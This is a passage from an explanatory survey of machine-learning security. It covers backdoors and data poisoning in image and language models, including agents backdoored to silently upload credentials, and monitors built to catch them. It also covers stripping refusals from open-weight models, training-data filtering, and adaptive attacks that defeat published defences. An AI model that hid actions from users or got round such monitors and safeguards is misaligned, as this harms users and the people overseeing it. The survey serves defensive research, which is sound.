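Even a genuine model in a safe format can have a backdoor. Hintersdorf and colleagues give the example of a face-recognition model with a backdoor triggered by a small white square. The attacker adds the square to some training photographs of different people and labels them all as one person, A. During training, the model can reduce its loss on these photographs by linking the square with A, since the square is the only thing the photographs have in common.

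Suppose the trained network contains a value that is 1 if the square is present and 0 otherwise, and adds 12 times this value to A's score. If the correct person's score is never more than 8 points above A's before this addition, the square always makes the model choose A. Without the square, the added term is zero, so a test on ordinary photographs shows normal accuracy.

Backdoors need very little poisoned data, meaning training data that an attacker has tampered with. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 language models with 600 million to 13 billion weights. They added documents that taught the models to write gibberish after a trigger phrase. The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 such documents, but 100 were not enough. In the largest model's training data, the 250 documents made up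 about 420,000 of 260 billion tokens, or 0.00016%. Mixing in more clean data did not weaken the backdoor, although continued training on clean data alone gradually weakened a similar one.

More complicated behaviour may need more poisoned examples. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) trained tool-using language models to upload the user's credentials once the system date reached 2026. In 161 training runs, the backdoor never worked with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, but it often did with 1,000 or more. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the data. But when they outnumbered clean ones, the model often uploaded credentials without the trigger too, which made the backdoor easier to notice.

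These figures come from language models and may not hold for image classifiers, but attackers can tamper with image collections cheaply. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) cites an estimate that poisoning 0.01% of LAION-400M, or roughly 40,000 of its approximately 400 million captioned web images, would cost about $60.

### Backdoors in a shared vision encoder

A backdoor in a published vision encoder can spread to every system built on it. Developers of multimodal models often leave the encoder's weights unchanged, as in the open model LLaVA, so the backdoor remains.

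Liu and Zhang (2025) demonstrated this in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders* with an attack called BadVision. They first looked for a faint pattern that, added to any picture, moved the encoder's output towards its output for a chosen target image. They then retrained the encoder to strengthen this effect while keeping its outputs for pictures without the pattern the same. Because the pattern already partly worked before the retraining, the weights needed only small changes.

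The attack succeeded more than 99% of the time, and multimodal models built on the encoder described the target image instead of the real one. Attacks computed on an unaltered public encoder can have a similar effect, but Liu and Zhang found them much less effective when the same faint pattern had to work on every picture.

A detector called DECREE searches for a small pattern that makes an encoder give nearly the same output for many different pictures. It detected an earlier backdoor, BadEncoder, but missed BadVision, because Liu and Zhang had also trained their encoder to ignore patterns other than the real trigger.

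### What inspection can find

IARPA, the US intelligence research agency, ran a backdoor detection programme called TrojAI. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes two main methods.

- Weight analysis looks for statistical anomalies in a model's weights. It is fast and works best on small models with clean ones for comparison. In large models, a backdoor's effect on the statistics is too small to stand out.
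- Trigger inversion tries to reconstruct the trigger. One such tool, Neural Cleanse, calculates the smallest change that makes images receive each label. If nine labels each require changes to at least 400 pixels and the tenth requires only 16, the tenth probably has a backdoor. This method was arguably the most successful in the programme's tests, but it takes much more computation.

Methods developed to detect backdoors in image models often failed on text, and Reese and colleagues consider traditional methods obsolete for large language models because these models accept too many possible inputs. Models can also develop similar weaknesses by accident, for example by associating cows with grass, so an anomaly does not prove sabotage. Even when a backdoor is found, nobody has a reliable way to remove it completely without damaging the model.

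Current tools can also fail against backdoors in image classifiers. In *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in two common types of classifier by strengthening a direction that the network already used to tell two categories apart. None of the five defences they tried, including Neural Cleanse, disabled the backdoor without making the model unusable. They conjecture, but have not proved, that detecting such a backdoor is infeasible in practice.

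Users can also monitor what a model does. Pallakonda and colleagues trained agents with a backdoor that made them upload credentials in at least 99.6% of triggered requests. The agents never mentioned the uploads in their replies under standard settings, and ordinary benchmarks did not reveal the backdoor. The researchers then built a monitor that checks each command before it runs. A small classifier picks out suspicious commands, and a language model judges whether the user's request justifies them.

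This monitor caught every malicious command and wrongly flagged 1.73% of legitimate ones. At that rate, an agent that issues 1,000 legitimate commands a day would trigger about 17 false alarms. But all the malicious commands were the same upload, so the monitor may miss other attacks. The method is also of little use for an image classifier that outputs only a label, because there is no separate action to check.

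### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Better tools will not find every backdoor. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves two results about efficient tests, meaning those whose running time does not grow too fast with model size.

The first result applies to any classifier that the tester can only query. The backdoor uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The attacker adds a part to the model that changes its answer when small details of the input contain a valid signature. The tester would have to forge a signature to find an input that reveals the backdoor. Eggen and colleagues note that someone with the weights could easily find the part that checks signatures.

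In the second result, the tester has the weights and even the training data, but the network must be of a simple kind. One version has a single hidden layer of ReLU neurons with random input weights. The network chooses between two labels by comparing the neurons' average output with a threshold. An honest developer draws each neuron's list of weights, g, from a normal distribution with variance 1 in every direction. The attacker instead uses

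g ~ N(0, I + θννᵀ),

which has variance 1 + θ along a secret direction ν and 1 in all directions at right angles to it. The attacker triggers the backdoor by changing an image x to x + λν.

Suppose x has length 10 and is at right angles to ν, with θ = 3, λ = 5 and a threshold of 5. A ReLU neuron's average output is about 0.4 times the standard deviation of its input.

| Network and image | Standard deviation | Average output |
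|---|---|---|
| Either network, original image | √100 = 10 | 4.0 |
| Honest network, altered image | √(100 + 25) ≈ 11.2 | 4.5 |
| Backdoored network, altered image | √(100 + 25 × 4) ≈ 14.1 | 5.6 |

Only the backdoored network crosses the threshold and changes its answer.

A tester could look for a direction with too much variance, but if that direction involves 10 of 1,000 pixel values, there are about 2.6 × 10²³ possible sets of 10 to check. The proof relies on the unproven assumption that no efficient shortcut exists for suitable settings.

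The result also assumes that the attacker controls the random numbers used in training and that honest weights follow a known distribution. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that the second condition does not hold for ordinary pre-trained models. An earlier method can hide backdoors in arbitrary networks, but it relies on a way of scrambling programs that is still impractical.

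Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, extended the theory to some deep networks. Their proof has three conditions:

- The first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses n input values into m.
- The later layers neither magnify nor shrink differences too much.
- The inputs are whole numbers within a limited range, such as brightness steps.

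The attacker knows a secret pattern z that substantially changes any image it is added to but has almost no effect on the network's output. Honest networks of this kind contain such patterns too, so even a tester with unlimited computing power could barely distinguish a backdoored network from an honest one if n is much larger than m. The attacker's advantage is knowing a pattern, since finding one is infeasible under standard cryptographic assumptions. The theorem does not cover most image classifiers, because they do not have a fixed random first layer.

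An attacker who can only poison training data cannot hide a backdoor this well. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, points out that a model that learns a backdoor from labelled examples has learned the rule for recognising the trigger. A defender with the model's weights and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can learn the same rule by repeating the training. The attacker therefore cannot use poisoning to install a rule that is too hard for this defender to learn.

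Kaneko's proof assumes that the defender knows the training method and has representative examples of the trigger, which may become available only after an attack. It also covers only backdoors that enter through the labels of poisoned data. A malicious publisher can alter the weights directly or choose the random numbers, so someone who downloads a model from a stranger can take little reassurance from the proof.

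### The position of a closed model's customer

A customer who uses a closed model through an API doesn't load a model file, so a malicious pickle file cannot compromise their computer. But the customer cannot analyse the weights or use them to reconstruct a trigger, and Goldwasser and colleagues showed that queries alone cannot reveal a signature-based backdoor, whatever kind of classifier the vendor uses.

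The customer therefore depends on the vendor to check its training data, its staff and any published components it uses. A vendor that builds on a backdoored vision encoder passes the fault to its customers, who may not know which encoder it uses. Reese and colleagues consider it impractical for any single organisation to vet all the outside data and models it relies on. If a model is published, other people can at least help look for faults.

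Customers can also introduce a backdoor themselves by fine-tuning a closed model on data they have not checked. Souly and colleagues repeated some of their fine-tuning experiments on GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public API, without access to its weights.

Customers of a closed model can still monitor the model's actions, since the monitor that Pallakonda and colleagues built needs only the commands an agent issues. The vendor can also replace a faulty model for all its customers at once, whereas downloaded copies remain in use until each user replaces them. But a vendor may update a model without telling its customers, whose earlier tests then no longer apply.

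## What happens to a model's safeguards once its weights are public?

When a developer publishes a model's weights, it loses control of every safeguard that runs outside the model, such as filters and account bans. Anyone who downloads the weights can also change the safeguards built into the model. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data has proved the most durable protection in tests. It worked well at limiting small models' knowledge of biological threats, but only slightly reduced a large model's hacking skill. Since nobody can recall a published model, its developer has to test before release what modified versions could do.

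### Safeguards outside and inside the model

A traffic-sign classifier can only name signs, so it has no dangerous abilities to restrict. A general-purpose language model may be able to explain how to culture a virus or write software that breaks into a computer, and developers try to stop it from doing so at several points. On a typical closed service, an input filter checks each request before the model receives it. The model may then refuse, because its developer trained it to turn down certain requests. If it answers, an output filter checks the text before the customer sees it.

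| Safeguard | Where it works | After publication |
|---|---|---|
| Input and output filters | The operator's server | Whoever runs a copy can leave them out |
| Account checks | The operator's sign-up process | Nobody needs an account to run a copy |
| Monitoring and bans | The operator's records | The developer cannot see private use and has no account to close |
| Later corrections | The operator's server | They reach only people who download the new version |
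| Trained refusals | The weights | Holders can remove them |
| Missing knowledge | The weights | Holders have to supply the knowledge themselves |

Suppose the input filter, the refusals and the output filter each miss one harmful request in ten. If they fail independently, one harmful request in 1,000 gets an answer. Without the two filters, one in ten does. If the refusals are removed too, every request gets an answer, though the model's abilities still limit how good that answer can be. Real safeguards are less independent, since a well-disguised request may get past all three.

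A closed operator can also learn from misuse. According to CBS News, Anthropic banned and reported the Claude accounts linked to possible biological-weapons work, and used its findings to strengthen its safeguards. The developer of an open-weight model has far less opportunity to do this. In 2026, the security company Mindgard bypassed the refusals of Kimi 2.6, an open-weight model from Moonshot, without changing its weights, and told Moonshot. Moonshot could correct the fault in its own service, but not in copies that people had already downloaded.

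Safeguards outside the model can still be useful when its weights are public. A company that offers the model to customers can filter their requests and close their accounts. This protects against misuse by those customers, but not by anyone who runs a separate copy.

People who have the weights can also remove the model's refusals, and many do. The maker of one program for doing this reported more than 3,500 altered models and 13 million downloads, according to a May 2026 Financial Times article that also ran in The Irish Times as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*.

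### Leaving dangerous material out of training

Refusals keep a model from outputting knowledge it learned in training. If the developer removes documents containing that knowledge before training, users can extract much less of it once the refusals are gone. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this by training several language models from scratch, all with the same architecture and 6.9 billion weights, and each on about 550 billion tokens of text. The models differed in whether the researchers had first filtered out material related to biological threats.

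The filter had up to two stages. The first flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list of specialised words, and more than 90% of documents passed without further checks. In the second stage, a small classifier determined which of the flagged documents to remove. Together, the two stages used less than 1% of the computation needed for training. The stricter version skipped the second stage and removed every flagged document, or 8.42% of the documents in the main training set. The researchers accepted the loss of some harmless biology in order to miss less of the dangerous material.

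O'Brien and colleagues measured the result with a public multiple-choice test of knowledge that is harmless in itself but related to biological threats. Always picking the longest answer would score 46% on this test, compared with 25% for random guessing among the four options. The researchers therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a version of the test that scores each possible answer separately, so that the model cannot compare them.

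The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, but they did about as well as the unfiltered model on tests of general knowledge and common sense.

The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models on 305 million tokens of text about the filtered subjects. The filtered models substantially resisted this through 10,000 training steps, more than ten times as many as earlier defences had withstood. Further training on unrelated text did not restore the knowledge.

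However, this attack was small, taking about 17 hours on two processors. At an assumed $3 per processor-hour, it would cost about $100, and an attacker with $1 million could buy nearly 10,000 times as much computing. Extra computing would help less without more text to train on, so the protection depends partly on how hard the missing documents are to find.

Filtering also does not stop a model from using information that somebody gives it. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered models did well when given a passage containing the answer to each question. They point out that a person who can find the right passage can read it without a model's help. But a model that can explain a specialist paper would still be useful to a novice who doesn't understand it.

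Training the models on false information worked less well than only filtering out the dangerous documents. The researchers had another model rewrite those documents with errors and added the results to the training data. This often raised the filtered models' test scores, perhaps because the false documents still made them more familiar with the subject.

Filtering can deprive honest users of useful knowledge, since a vaccine researcher may need the same information as an attacker. The operator of a closed model can filter the training data and then let approved customers connect the model to a database of the missing material, as O'Brien and colleagues suggest. The developer of an open-weight model cannot distinguish between users in this way, because everyone receives the same file. Kawin Ethayarajh of the University of Chicago warned in the Financial Times report that a model trained without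 information about a danger may not detect that someone is using it for harm. He offered no test of this, but the possibility is a reason to keep other safeguards alongside filtering.

### Why hacking is harder to filter out

In October 2026, Moonshot tried filtering on a much larger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is a further-trained version of the 2.8-trillion-weight Kimi K3. During development, Moonshot noticed that the model was getting steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the company traced this to security material in the general training data and to security tasks among the model's practice exercises. Moonshot removed both from the training of the version it released and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

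It then compared this version with one trained without the cuts. Each model had three attempts to exploit recently disclosed flaws in real software, including the Linux kernel. In *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, Constantin (2026) also gives the scores for two other models.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
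| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. Without them, the model would have outperformed Kimi K3 by 57.2 percentage points. The cuts removed only about a sixth of that lead, so anyone who switched from the old model to the new one still gained a far better hacking tool.

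One reason for the difference from biology is that hacking draws heavily on ordinary programming skill, while much of the dangerous knowledge in biology consists of particular facts about particular organisms and techniques. Those facts appear mainly in specialist documents with distinctive vocabulary, so a developer can find most of the documents with a word list, and a model trained without them can still write a good essay or fix a program. But a programmer who checks that a message fits into the memory reserved for it is looking for the same mistake as an attacker, so removing everything that teaches a model to find such mistakes would also make it a poor programmer.

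The information needed for an attack on software is also easier to supply. Moonshot's test gave the model the program's source code and a short hint, and O'Brien and colleagues' results suggest that filtering does little once a model is given the relevant facts. A model can also practise on software by running it and seeing the result, whereas a biological procedure has to be tried in a laboratory.

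The two experiments also differ in other ways, so they do not show exactly how much of the contrast is due to the subject. O'Brien and colleagues filtered from the start of training, while Moonshot began with a model that could already solve a third of the tasks. O'Brien and colleagues also tested factual knowledge, whereas Moonshot tested whether the model could complete an attack. A filtered model might do better on a practical biology task than on a quiz if general scientific skill can make up for some missing facts.

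Partial filtering may achieve little even in biology. OpenAI cut several collections of biology training data by about half when it trained gpt-oss, the open-weight model it published in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) compared it with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability trained without this reduction. After both models were trained further to stop them from refusing, they did about equally well on biology. Half of a large collection probably still covers most of the important facts, since many appear in more than one document.

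### Training a model to resist changes

Developers can also try to train a finished model to be tamper-resistant, so that later training does not bring its dangerous abilities back. This would be especially valuable for preventing the model's use in hacking, where the developer cannot simply leave the knowledge out.

O'Brien and colleagues cite a series of independent studies in which several hundred steps of further training, or fewer, consistently undid the existing methods. In separate evaluations by Qi and colleagues in 2024 and Che and colleagues in 2025, one well-known method, TAR, struggled to resist further training and made the models less fluent and worse at unrelated tasks. Users would therefore get a worse model, even though an attacker could still remove the protection.

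Che and colleagues found better results for circuit breaking, which trains a model to scramble its internal processing of harmful text. O'Brien and colleagues therefore used it as their main comparison. Circuit breaking was about as good as filtering while the weights stayed the same, and better on some multiple-choice questions. But it quickly stopped working under further training, even when the training data was unrelated to biology. A company that adapts a model to its own documents could therefore remove the protection by accident.

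A likely explanation is that late training changes how a model uses its knowledge more than the knowledge itself. In a 2023 study, Jain and colleagues described the typical effect as a thin "wrapper" around abilities that remain. An attacker then has to undo only the wrapper, rather than teach the model a missing subject, as they would with a filtered model.

Circuit breaking is still useful alongside filtering because it can stop a model from using dangerous text that somebody supplies. Models with both protections withstood some attacks better than models with only one. None of the defences, alone or together, withstood an attack that combined further training with supplied text. For now, developers cannot rely on tamper resistance to keep a dangerous ability from someone who has the weights.

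### Testing what a model could become

A developer that cannot lock a model's weights can at least estimate what an attacker could do with them. Before a closed release, the developer mainly needs to know how the model behaves with its safeguards in place:

risk of a closed release = h(m, s),

where m is the model, s stands for the safeguards and h for the harm that the two together allow. If h turns out to be higher than expected, the developer can strengthen s or withdraw m. For an open release, the safeguards outside the model drop out and the model itself can change:

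risk of an open release = max h(m′), over every m′ that an attacker could make from m.

The attacker can also leave the model as it is, so the maximum harm is at least that of the unaltered model without outside safeguards. Testing only how often the released model refuses gives little information about this maximum. Because a release is permanent, the estimate should also allow for better training methods and cheaper computing in later years.

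Wallace and colleagues tried to estimate the maximum for gpt-oss before its release. They acted as an attacker with technical expertise, specialised data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to train a comparable model from scratch. The last condition matters because an organisation that could build such a model itself would gain less from the release.

OpenAI researchers made versions of gpt-oss that almost never refused requests, with little loss of general ability. They then used OpenAI's own training system to train the model further in biology and hacking. The biology training used specialist questions and improved the model's use of a web browser. The hacking training used 264 security puzzles from competitions. OpenAI did not publish the altered weights.

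The researchers compared the results for gpt-oss with those for o3, a closed OpenAI model, to help estimate the absolute risk of gpt-oss. For the biology tests, they used a version of o3 without refusals. OpenAI had judged that o3 was below its "High" level of danger, which in biology means that a model can give novices meaningful extra help in creating known biological threats. The researchers also compared gpt-oss with DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, open-weight models that attackers could already download. This helped to estimate its marginal risk, meaning the danger gpt-oss would add to what was already available.

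The biology training made a clear difference. On one set of long questions about creating biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the altered model scored above the human expert baseline of about 20%. The altered model still did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. It scored one point higher than o3 on one of the four main biology tests and lower on the other three. In further tests with the non-profit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with a web browser.

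The hacking training achieved little. The altered model improved slightly on professional-level puzzles, by less than the margin of error, and still scored below o3. In simulated computer networks, none of the models succeeded without hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as giving up too early or managing time badly, which training on security puzzles did not fix. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional-level ones. An attacker searching public code for flaws might manage that many attempts, but so many attempts on a live system would probably attract attention.

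OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the altered model did not reach the High level in either field. Another open-weight model already scored at or near gpt-oss's level on most of the biology tests. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological capability, and OpenAI went ahead with the release.

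Although the study's title describes a worst case, its best altered model gives only a lower limit on what an attacker could achieve, because the researchers could try only some of the possible changes. Their training sets were fairly small, they gave the model only simple tools, and they did not restore the dangerous documents that OpenAI had filtered out. Their estimate of marginal risk, however, may be too high, because they did not give the rival open models the same extra training. For a model close to the danger level, underestimating what an attacker could achieve is the more serious error.

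### Newer models and the limits of comparison

The findings on gpt-oss are weak evidence about later models. Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking score came from a different test, but it exploited 81% of a set of real software flaws, so poor time management clearly no longer keeps it harmless. Moonshot's comparison roughly indicates how much an attacker could recover. An attacker with the removed material and enough computing power might bring the released model close to the unfiltered version's 90.5%. Training aimed directly at hacking could take it further, since the unfiltered version had picked up much of its skill from general programming data.

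Developers can leave time for outside tests by offering a model as a closed service first. Moonshot did this with Kimi K3, which it launched on 16 July 2026 with the weights due by 27 July. Two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, evaluated its hacking abilities in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). During those 11 days, Moonshot could still have changed the model or kept its weights private. But 11 days is little time for testers to retrain a model of that size, even if the developer gives them the weights.

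Moonshot made its decision about K3.1 Pro by comparing it with other models. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* quotes the company's aim of not releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". According to Maier, the company said that K3.1 Pro was still behind closed models that had been publicly available for at least three months. This rule allows open-weight models to become more dangerous as closed ones do. It also treats a closed model with filters and account bans as equivalent to an open-weight model that anybody can run without them.

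Comparing a release only with earlier open-weight models has a similar weakness. Suppose the danger level on some test is 80 points and the best open-weight model scores 60. Ten releases that each add 2 points will reach the danger level, though each scores only slightly higher than the one before. Wallace and colleagues recognised this problem and recommended that developers consider absolute as well as marginal risk. They expected that even small open-weight models might eventually reach OpenAI's High level if progress continued. They also expected that releasing such models safely would require better ways to prevent harmful retraining and stronger defences in society against biological and computer attacks.

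## Which defences still work when the attacker knows everything?

Adversarial training and randomised smoothing still help an image classifier when the attacker knows its weights and every detail of the defence. They protect only against small changes to an image, and they make the classifier less accurate, increase the computation it needs, or both. One of the best published models for ImageNet photographs labels 84% of unaltered images correctly and 71% under attack. Most other defences looked strong until someone designed an attack for them. Researchers disagree about whether a defence that fails against a fully informed attacker can still be worth using.

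### What could serve as the key?

In 1883, the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should cause no trouble if it falls into enemy hands. Cryptographers now use the name Kerckhoffs's principle for the rule that a system should stay secure even when everything about it except its key is public. The key is a small secret that users can replace quickly if it leaks, whereas users who relied on a secret design would need a new system. Designers need not publish the design, but they should assume that opponents know it, because people take bribes, lose equipment and take software apart.

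A machine-learning system has several secrets that could act as the key.

| Secret | How the operator replaces it | How an attacker can manage without it |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | By training the model again | Transfer attacks and query attacks |
| A secret change to every input | Usually by training the model again | Query attacks |
| Fresh random numbers for each query | Automatically, every time | Averaging over many draws |
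| The secret value in Blacklight's fingerprints | By picking a new value and clearing the store | OARS, which learns from rejections |

The weights make a poor key because they are large, training new ones is expensive, and an on-device model gives every customer a copy. Replacing a stolen cipher key makes it useless, but stolen weights remain a useful surrogate for their replacement because new weights tend to share many of the old ones' errors. Mądry and colleagues showed this in a test with a separately trained copy.

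A secret input transformation could shuffle the pixels in each 4 × 4 block of an image, using the same secret order in training and in use. There are about 21 trillion possible orders, too many to try one by one. However, a nearly correct guess may give partly correct labels, from which the attacker could infer that the guess was close. A good cipher avoids this by producing nonsense unless the key is exactly right. A query attack does not require knowing the order. Changing the order would also mean retraining the model, since it learned from images shuffled in the old one.

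Random numbers and Blacklight's secret value are much easier to replace, which limits the damage from a leak. But a defence with a replaceable secret can still fail for other reasons. Feng and colleagues beat Blacklight without learning its secret value.

### Defences that hide the gradient

Many defences try to stop an attacker from calculating a useful gradient, without removing the errors that the gradient would help the attacker find. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes three ways this happens and an attack for each.

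In the first, the defence includes a step with no useful slope. Suppose it rounds every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 16. Both 123 and 124 become 128, so a small change has no effect and the gradient is zero. The attacker can run the real defence forwards but leave out the rounding when working backwards. If g(x) is the rounded image and f the classifier, the approximation is

∇ₓf(g(x)) ≈ ∇f(z), calculated at z = g(x).

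This works because g(x) is close to x. If the gradient indicates that the pixel should be darker, a few steps lower it from 123 to 119, and its rounded value drops from 128 to 112. Changing the pixel by 4 brightness levels therefore changes the classifier's input by 16.

In the second, the defence changes the image or the model at random for each query, so that a single gradient is unreliable. The attacker averages the gradients over many random changes t:

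∇E[f(t(x))] = E[∇f(t(x))],

where E means the average. If a pixel's true effect is 1 and the randomness typically adds an error of 5, one sample is almost useless. The average of 100 samples has a typical error of only 0.5.

In the third, the image passes through such a long chain of calculations that the gradient becomes too small or too large to use. The attacker gets round this by rewriting the problem in terms of other variables that do not pass through the chain.

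Athalye and colleagues tested nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. The new attacks reduced the accuracy of four of these to 0%, including both that were meant to protect ImageNet classifiers, and reduced two others to 5% and 9%. The seventh kept 55% accuracy on handwritten digits.

The other two defences were forms of adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues' version was still 47% accurate, close to their own earlier measurement.

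An evaluator can often spot obfuscated gradients without designing a new attack. Athalye and colleagues list several warning signs:

- A one-step attack works better than one with many steps.
- A black-box attack works better than a white-box attack.
- Random guessing finds adversarial examples that the gradient misses.
- A larger perturbation budget does not make the attack more successful, or an unlimited one does not make it succeed every time.

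### Later re-evaluations

Researchers have repeatedly broken published defences. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports that researchers evaded ten detection methods in 2017 and broke another thirteen defences from 2018 to 2020. By 2025, later analysis had shown more than thirty published defences to be ineffective, according to *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025).

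Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, tested a classifier that combines the results from several noisy versions of an image at different sizes. They found that its randomness and its method of combining results hid the gradient. A bug in the first version of their attack made the changes to the images ten times larger than the budget allowed, but the defence still failed badly when they fixed the bug and repeated the test.

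*Keep It Real* (2025) examined defences that compress and rebuild an image before classifying it, to try to remove the attacker's changes. One of them, Hyperprior, seemed almost immune to a standard white-box attack but did much worse against a black-box attack, which is a warning sign of hidden gradients. It failed when the attacker calculated gradients using a trained imitation of the compressor. Another compressor, designed to produce more realistic images, held up well against the same kinds of attack, so not every defence of this type depends on hidden gradients.

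*Backdoor as Probe* (2026) tests its own CLIP defence, which monitors a signal inside the model, against an adaptive attack that tries to cause an error while keeping the signal low. The attack was most effective when it gave the second aim a small weight, and less effective when that weight was ten times larger. The test covered only a few weights, so a better choice might reduce the accuracy further.

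| Defence | Accuracy under a standard or earlier attack | Accuracy under an adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble Everything Everywhere, CIFAR-10 | 62% | 11% |
| Ensemble Everything Everywhere, CIFAR-100 | 48% | 14% |
| Hyperprior compression | 78.8% | 1.0% |
| Backdoor as Probe, ImageNet | 39.6% | 27.2% |

The last of these is still far better than undefended CLIP, which was only 0.3% accurate under the same adaptive attack.

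Closed services can also distort the scores they return to mislead query attacks. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) shows that adaptive attacks can bypass leading defences of this kind, and adds that researchers have rarely studied adaptive attacks in black-box settings. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) proposes a distortion that always pushes the attacker in the same wrong direction, so averaging, which reduces random errors, does not remove it. This defence did better than two rivals against the stronger of two adaptive attacks, though the paper acknowledges that this does not prove the constant error was the reason. An attacker with the weights could ignore the distorted scores and calculate the true ones.

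Defences for language models have had similar problems. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports adaptive attacks that bypass defences against jailbreaks and against malicious instructions hidden in material a model reads. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) describes a layered defence for models that look up documents before answering. Its first layer uses fixed thresholds, and an attacker can defeat that layer using only the published specification.

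Designing an adaptive attack used to take an expert's time, but AI can now do some of the work. In March 2025, Carlini and colleagues found that the best AI agent broke 21% of 51 real defence implementations, and models have become far more capable since then. *Claudini* (2026) argues that any new defence should at least withstand attacks that an AI agent develops automatically.

### Adversarial training

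Ordinary training minimises the average loss on the training images. Adversarial training minimises the average of the worst loss that an attacker could cause on each image:

minimise over w: E[ max L(w, x + δ, y) ], where |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every i.

The maximum is over all permitted changes δ, and E is the average over the training images x and their labels y. The developer runs PGD on each image to approximate the maximum, then adjusts the weights w to reduce the loss on the altered image.

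A small example shows why adversarial training works and why it reduces accuracy. Suppose each image contains one strong clue worth 0.5 points towards the correct label, and 1,000 faint clues worth 0.01 points each. A linear classifier that adds up the faint clues gives the correct label a lead of 10 points. An attacker who can shift every clue by 8/255, or about 0.031, can move that total by 31 points and reverse the answer. Under the same attack, a classifier that uses only the strong clue keeps a lead of 0.47 points. Adversarial training therefore favours the strong clue, which makes the model less accurate on ordinary images where that clue is unclear and the faint ones would have helped.

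RobustBench, a public leaderboard, compares defended models under AutoAttack. It generally excludes randomised defences without a provable guarantee, because randomness often only makes gradients harder to calculate. The table shows RobustBench's most robust models, as *VanillaBench* recorded them in July 2026, and a stronger ImageNet result from *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024). The last column gives the best undefended model in *VanillaBench*.

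| Images | Budget ε | Unaltered images | Under AutoAttack | Best undefended model, unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.3% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 75.1% | 44.8% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet, RobustBench | 4/255 | 78.8% | 62.1% | 91.0% |
| ImageNet, Wang and colleagues | 4/255 | 83.9% | 71.0% | 91.0% |

The RobustBench models date from 2024, so newer methods might do better. All three use MeanSparse, which removes small variations inside an adversarially trained model. In *MeanSparse* (2024), an adaptive attack on a small CIFAR-10 model reduced the benefit of this step but did not eliminate it.

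Defended models are less accurate than undefended ones on unaltered images, partly because the undefended models have better architectures. *VanillaBench* compared 30 defended ImageNet models with ordinary models of the same architecture and still found an average gap of 8.5 percentage points. With that gap, a service that checks a million images a day would make about 85,000 more errors a day, even if nobody attacked it.

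Adversarial training also takes more computation. With ten PGD steps per image, each training step takes nine times the usual computation, according to *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024). Wang and colleagues cite a range of 3 to 30 times overall. They reduced the computation by training mostly on small images with one-step attacks, then finishing with a short stage on full-size images with three-step attacks. In a test on a smaller model, halving the images' height and width in the main stage saved 75% of the computation and lowered accuracy under attack by about two points. This made it practical to train a model with a billion weights on more than a billion images. Once trained, such a model runs as fast as an ordinary one of the same design.

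More computing power alone is unlikely to solve the problem. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated how accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 grows with model size and training data, and predicted that it would level off near 90%. With the methods of 2024, reaching that level would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 leading AI chips. In a small study, people also labelled only about 90% of the attacked images correctly, because the attack had made some of them look like something else, so perfect accuracy on this test is not a sensible goal.

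A model trained against one kind of change may be weak against others. Wang and colleagues trained their model only against attacks that limited how much each pixel could change. It was 70.4% accurate against attacks that limited the overall length of the change, but 46.7% accurate against attacks that limited the sum of all the changes. None of these limits covers an attacker who crops the picture or puts a sticker on it.

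### Randomised smoothing

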